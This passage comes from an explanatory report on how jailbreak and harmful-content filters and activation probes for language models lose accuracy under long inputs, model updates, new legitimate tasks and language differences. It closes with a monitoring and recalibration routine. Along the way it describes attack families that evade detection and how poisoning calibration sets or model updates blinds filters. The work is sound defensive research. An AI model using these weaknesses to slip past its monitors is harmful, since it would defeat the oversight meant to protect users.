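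Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.942 would give a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%. The TPR for the SAA prompts on Llama-2 is far lower because their scores cluster just below the threshold. If every attack in a family scores above 94% of benign prompts and below the other 6%, the AUC is 0.94, but the TPR at an FPR of 5% is zero.

A slightly lower threshold would raise the TPR for SAA on Llama-2 from 11.4% to 100%, while raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%. On a test set of 500 benign prompts, wrongful blocks would increase from 27 to 38. With a TPR floor of 80%, the normalized two-way area for this family is zero at an FPR cap of 5% and between 0.24 and 0.46 at a cap of 10%.

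HiddenDetect on Llama-3 failed in the opposite way in the study. After recalibration, its FPR was 4.0%, within the 5% limit, but it caught none of the attacks from SAA. Its AUC for SAA was 0.090, meaning that a benign prompt outscored an attack 91% of the time. An operator who checked only benign traffic would not have noticed the failure.

Results were much worse at a target FPR of 1%. No detector that uses internal signals averaged a TPR above 41.6% over the twelve families, although average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

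The study counts attack prompts rather than harmful answers. Many jailbreak prompts fail even without a filter, so this could make the filters look worse than they are. The attackers also didn't adapt to the detectors, which could make the filters look better than they are.

### Legitimate tasks that resemble attacks

Some new benign traffic resembles harm so closely that changing the threshold cannot fully solve the problem. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a guard against malicious instructions spreading from one AI agent to another. It flags a reply that shares too much text with the documents the agent has read. But users often ask an agent to quote a document or reuse a template, and those replies also share a lot of text.

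Xiao used replies from two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, to four kinds of legitimate email task: acknowledging a message, quoting it, paraphrasing it and reusing a template. For each model, he set the threshold on 192 of these replies so that at most three would trigger an alert. He then tested that threshold on 192 replies to new request templates with differently formatted source documents.

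| | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on calibration replies | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| Alerts on new legitimate replies | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |

If the new replies had resembled the old ones, this rule would have flagged about 2% of them on average. The new threshold also caught far fewer successful attacks. Xiao counted an output as a successful attack if two later agents followed the planted instruction. The guard's default threshold caught 11 of 19 such outputs, all from gpt-6-luna, and the new threshold caught one.

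The default threshold wasn't usable either, since it flagged 70 of the 192 new legitimate replies from gpt-6-luna and 98 of those from gpt-6.1-sol. For gpt-6.1-sol, it flagged every quotation and every reused template, but no acknowledgments. The AUC between successful attacks and legitimate replies was 0.64 for gpt-6-luna, so the ranking was poor regardless of the threshold. The guard needs information that text overlap can't provide, such as whether the user asked for a quotation.

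The exact rates are weak evidence about real email, because half of the legitimate tasks required copying. Xiao also changed the request templates and document formats together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a threshold with no false alerts on 192 examples can still flag a third of legitimate tasks when the templates and formats change slightly.

### Very long inputs

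A change in prompt length can raise either error rate, depending on how the filter combines evidence. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for most of the probes. They then tested the probes on benign coding requests lengthened with whole code repositories, to more than 900,000 tokens on average, and on harmful requests lengthened in a similar way.

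| Probe | FPR, short | FPR, long | Miss rate, short | Miss rate, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The linear probe averages over every token, so one harmful sentence barely affects the score of a million-token prompt. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but that didn't solve this problem. MultiMax uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, which preserves the signal from a harmful sentence but gives a long benign prompt many more chances to trigger a block. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of being blocked, and a million-token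 prompt a 63% chance.

The rolling attention probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect but a harmful sentence still stands out. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

Each probe used one threshold for all inputs, so the results don't show how much of the failure came from poor ranking. Because the attention probe had an FPR of 0.0% on long prompts, a lower threshold for those prompts might have caught many of the attacks it missed while keeping the FPR under a cap.

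The rolling attention probe handled length well, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively, but it is far more expensive to run than a probe.

### A new model under the same probe

A probe reads the activations of one model, so an update to that model can change the probe's scores even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to give an FPR of 1%. They then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the same probes and thresholds.

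The researchers ran 18 main tests on 16 model updates. In the first nine tests, the old model was a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the new one was usually its chat version. In the other nine, the new model was usually a later chat model or came from a later stage of training. The researchers counted a false positive rate (FPR) as damaged if it at least doubled or fell by at least half.

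| Result at the old threshold | First nine tests | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| FPR at least doubled | 8 | 2 |
| FPR fell by at least half | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller change | 1 | 6 |

The FPR rose most when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.0058. The update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model was the only one in the other direction. It lowered the TPR from 73.8% to 36.5%, and AUC again hardly changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973.

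The tests of updates to chat models formatted prompts differently from the tests of the step from a base model, so the results can't separate the effect of the prompt format from the effect of the type of change. They therefore don't show that updates to chat models are much safer.

Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) found that some updates also damage the ranking. He tested four kinds of probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median loss of TPR at an FPR of 1% was 10 percentage points across all updates.

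By Duan's criteria for AUC, none of the 18 probes in Shire and Kim's main tests had gone out of date. When they fine-tuned a model themselves, AUC fell much less than Duan had found, and they don't know why. Until someone explains the difference, an operator should check both the ranking and the threshold after an update.

The repairs also differ. Duan used unlabeled prompts to map the new model's activations back onto the old ones, which restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed repair. When Shire and Kim tried this with two mapping methods, one method left the FPR above 1.5 times its target or below two-thirds of it in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts instead brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target in each of the first nine tests. The reset doesn't necessarily restore the old TPR, though. In the test with the largest increase in FPR, the TPR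 was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

### What a pooled figure hides

An average over all users or all attacks can look acceptable even when one group has a much higher error rate. If 95% of benign traffic has an FPR of 0.8% and the other 5% has an FPR of 5%, the overall FPR is 1.01%, barely above a 1% cap. Yet the smaller group is blocked about six times as often as the larger one.

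The two-way area can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose one attack family makes up 10% of the harmful test items and always scores below every benign item. With a TPR floor of 80%, the area uses the lowest-scoring 20% of harmful items, and half of them are from that family. If the filter ranks everything else perfectly, the normalized area is 0.5, which would be a good result for most filters. To detect such a family, an operator needs to calculate the area, or the TPR at the cap, for each family separately.

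The attack family with the lowest TPR usually matters more than the average across families, since a persistent attacker will keep using whatever works. MTK's TPR on Llama-3 averaged 74.2% across families but was 0.2% on SAA. The average also depends on how many families of each kind a researcher included. A low TPR matters less for a family that rarely gets a harmful answer out of the model, since missing those prompts does little damage.

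Different attack families can also need very different thresholds. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) needed a threshold of 0.03 to detect DrAttack prompts well, while its default of 0.25 caught all the prompts in two other families. Using the lowest threshold for everything would produce more false positives on benign traffic.

Differences between languages cause the same problem for legitimate users. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studies models that handle a request automatically only if they are confident enough. The threshold that kept errors within 5% was 0.52 for English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends calibrating for each language separately, never on pooled data. Neither study tests harmful-content filters. With separate thresholds, a filter has to identify the language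 correctly, which is harder for languages with little training data, and attackers may switch to whichever language has the weakest protection.

Reporting only the FPR for each language can mislead. A filter that handles a language poorly may score everything in that language low, so it blocks few legitimate users but also misses most of the harm aimed at them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when judged by FPR alone. Developers should publish both error rates for each language, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does.

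Small groups produce extreme results by chance. Suppose ten languages all have a true FPR of 1%, and an evaluator tests 500 benign items in each. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 1.7% on average. Sabadin and colleagues warn that this effect inflates the gap between the best and worst languages. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes a video moderation system whose FPR was 8 percentage points higher for one group than for another. The gap came from 2 false positives among 12 items in one group and 4 among 46 in the other, and it was not statistically significant.

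One solution is to cap the upper confidence limit on each group's FPR. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, did this for detectors of AI-written text on eight kinds of website content. They set one threshold for an overall FPR of 0.1%, then required the 95% upper limit on the FPR to be at most 1% for every kind of content. One DeBERTa-based detector wrongly flagged only 7 of 7,521 human texts, but it failed this requirement because its upper limit was 1.20% for one kind.

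That failure is less serious than it sounds because the reviews section had only 521 human texts, so two false positives are enough to give an upper limit of 1.20%. Most sections had 1,000. The rule is therefore stricter for small groups, which is sensible when a wrongful block does serious harm, but failing it doesn't prove that the detector treats the group unfairly.

An evaluator should report the worst group's error rate when the groups were chosen in advance and each has enough items to measure that rate. For an FPR limit of 1%, each group needs at least 300 benign items. For smaller groups, the evaluator can publish the counts and intervals, collect more data, or combine similar groups before looking at the results.

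### A monitoring routine

An operator can run most of the necessary checks without labeling anything new. The intervals below are reasonable starting points for a large service.

| Check | When | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic blocked, by language and input length | Daily | More harm, or higher scores for benign traffic |
| Mean, spread and 99th percentile of scores for the same groups | Daily | A change in traffic that hasn't yet affected many decisions |
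| Share of stored benign prompts above the threshold | After every change to the model, its prompt or its number format | A threshold that no longer fits the model |
| TPR on stored harmful prompts, by family | After the same changes | Lost detection of known kinds of harm |
| Both error rates on a labeled sample of live traffic | Monthly, and after any alarm | New benign tasks and new kinds of harm |

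The first two checks can't detect a new kind of harm that gets the same scores as ordinary traffic. Finding it requires labeling a sample that includes low-scoring items.

The stored benign prompts are the most useful check after a model update. With 10,000 of them and a target of 1%, about 100 should score above the threshold, and 200 would mean that the FPR on those prompts has doubled. Shire and Kim also estimated the change from the scores' mean μ and standard deviation σ, with T for the threshold:

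estimated change in FPR = ( 1 − Φ( (T − μ_new) ÷ σ_new ) ) ÷ ( 1 − Φ( (T − μ_old) ÷ σ_old ) ).

If the threshold is 2.326 and the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2, the estimated FPR rises from 1% to 6.4%. Across all the layers tested in the first group of updates, this estimate flagged 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the others. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold did about as well, flagging 94% and clearing 89%, so most operators can use the count instead. A rule based on AUC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases.

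Stored harmful prompts can reveal a loss of detection that stored benign prompts can't. In one experiment, an attacker who controlled the model update reduced detection of a single category of harm, and the checks on benign scores and overall AUC missed the change in three of five runs. A check using a separate set of 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category caught it in all three. However, the researchers designed this check after seeing the attack, and nobody tried to evade it.

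**When to recalibrate.** An operator should reset the threshold when the FPR has moved away from its target but the classifier still ranks items well. Stored benign prompts are enough for this after a model update, but the operator needs recent ones if legitimate traffic has changed. *SpecGuard* (2026), a study of a detector for hidden backdoors in language models, likewise recommends calibrating on representative traffic instead of training a different detector for each kind of task.

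The calibration data should cover several complete weeks. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies systems for detecting customers who try to copy a model through its answers. Thresholds set on early weeks raised an alarm in 12% of later weeks that had no attack, instead of the intended 1%. Shuffling individual accounts to simulate a normal week didn't work, because it removed the trends and clusters of real weeks. Resampling whole past weeks worked better.

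Recalibrating automatically on unlabeled traffic is risky. A rule that always blocks the same share of traffic will raise the threshold during a wave of attacks, when the filter should be blocking more. When Shire and Kim tested a similar rule, with the harmful share rising from 1% to 5% during an update, TPR fell to between 21% and 32%.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim planted high-scoring harmful prompts in a calibration set, where they made up ten of the 1,000 prompts (1%). When the threshold was reset on this set, the planted prompts took up all ten places above it, so the filter caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

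**When to retrain.** A filter needs retraining when its TPR at the FPR cap stays below the floor after recalibration, or when it ranks examples from an important family or language poorly. The new training data should include the traffic that caused the failure, such as long prompts or quotations that users asked for. A probe may also need retraining after its model is fine-tuned, although Duan's results suggest trying realignment first, which takes less work. If only prevalence has changed, the error rates stay within their limits without a new threshold or classifier, but the operator may need more reviewers.

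After retraining, the operator has to retest every family, not just the one that failed. *Beyond AUROC* replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples resembling SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.
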